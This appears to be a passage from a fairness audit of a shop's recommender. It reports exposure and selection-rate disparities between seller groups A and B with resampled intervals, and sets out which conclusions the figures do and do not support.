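| Concentration | Gini coefficient 0.40 over all items; attainable range 0 to 0.97 |
| Relevance | Not measured |

The main measure is the ratio of selection rates. The intervals in the next table come from resampling users, so they apply to the current 100 items.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Attainable range |
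|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates, B ÷ A | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Difference in rates, A − B | 0.94 points | 0.7 to 1.1 | −15 to 3.75 |
| Exposure ratio, logarithmic weights | 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Exposure ratio, patience 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0 upwards, no limit |

Resampling items instead gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 for the ratio of selection rates.

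From this report, a reader could reasonably conclude that the shop showed the average B item 29% less often than the average A item, and that B fell 150 placements short of its catalogue share. The reader could also reasonably expect a similar disparity among other users like these while the catalogue and the recommender stay the same. The disparity is larger under both attention models.

The candidate sets suggest that the shop's engineers should start with the first stage, since the ranking model already favours the B items it receives.

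The shop could not conclude from the report that the recommender disadvantages sellers from B's region in general. The interval from resampling items includes 1, and if B had supplied two of the ten bestsellers instead of one, the ratio would have been about 0.97. To investigate further, the shop could audit a larger catalogue or repeat the audit after many new sellers have joined.

It also wouldn't justify saying that B's items deserved the missing 150 placements, since the audit didn't measure relevance. B's exposure could be slightly more than its relevance warrants or far less, depending on its share of the relevance in the shop. To find out, the shop would need evidence about items it rarely shows, for example from a few lists with randomly chosen items.
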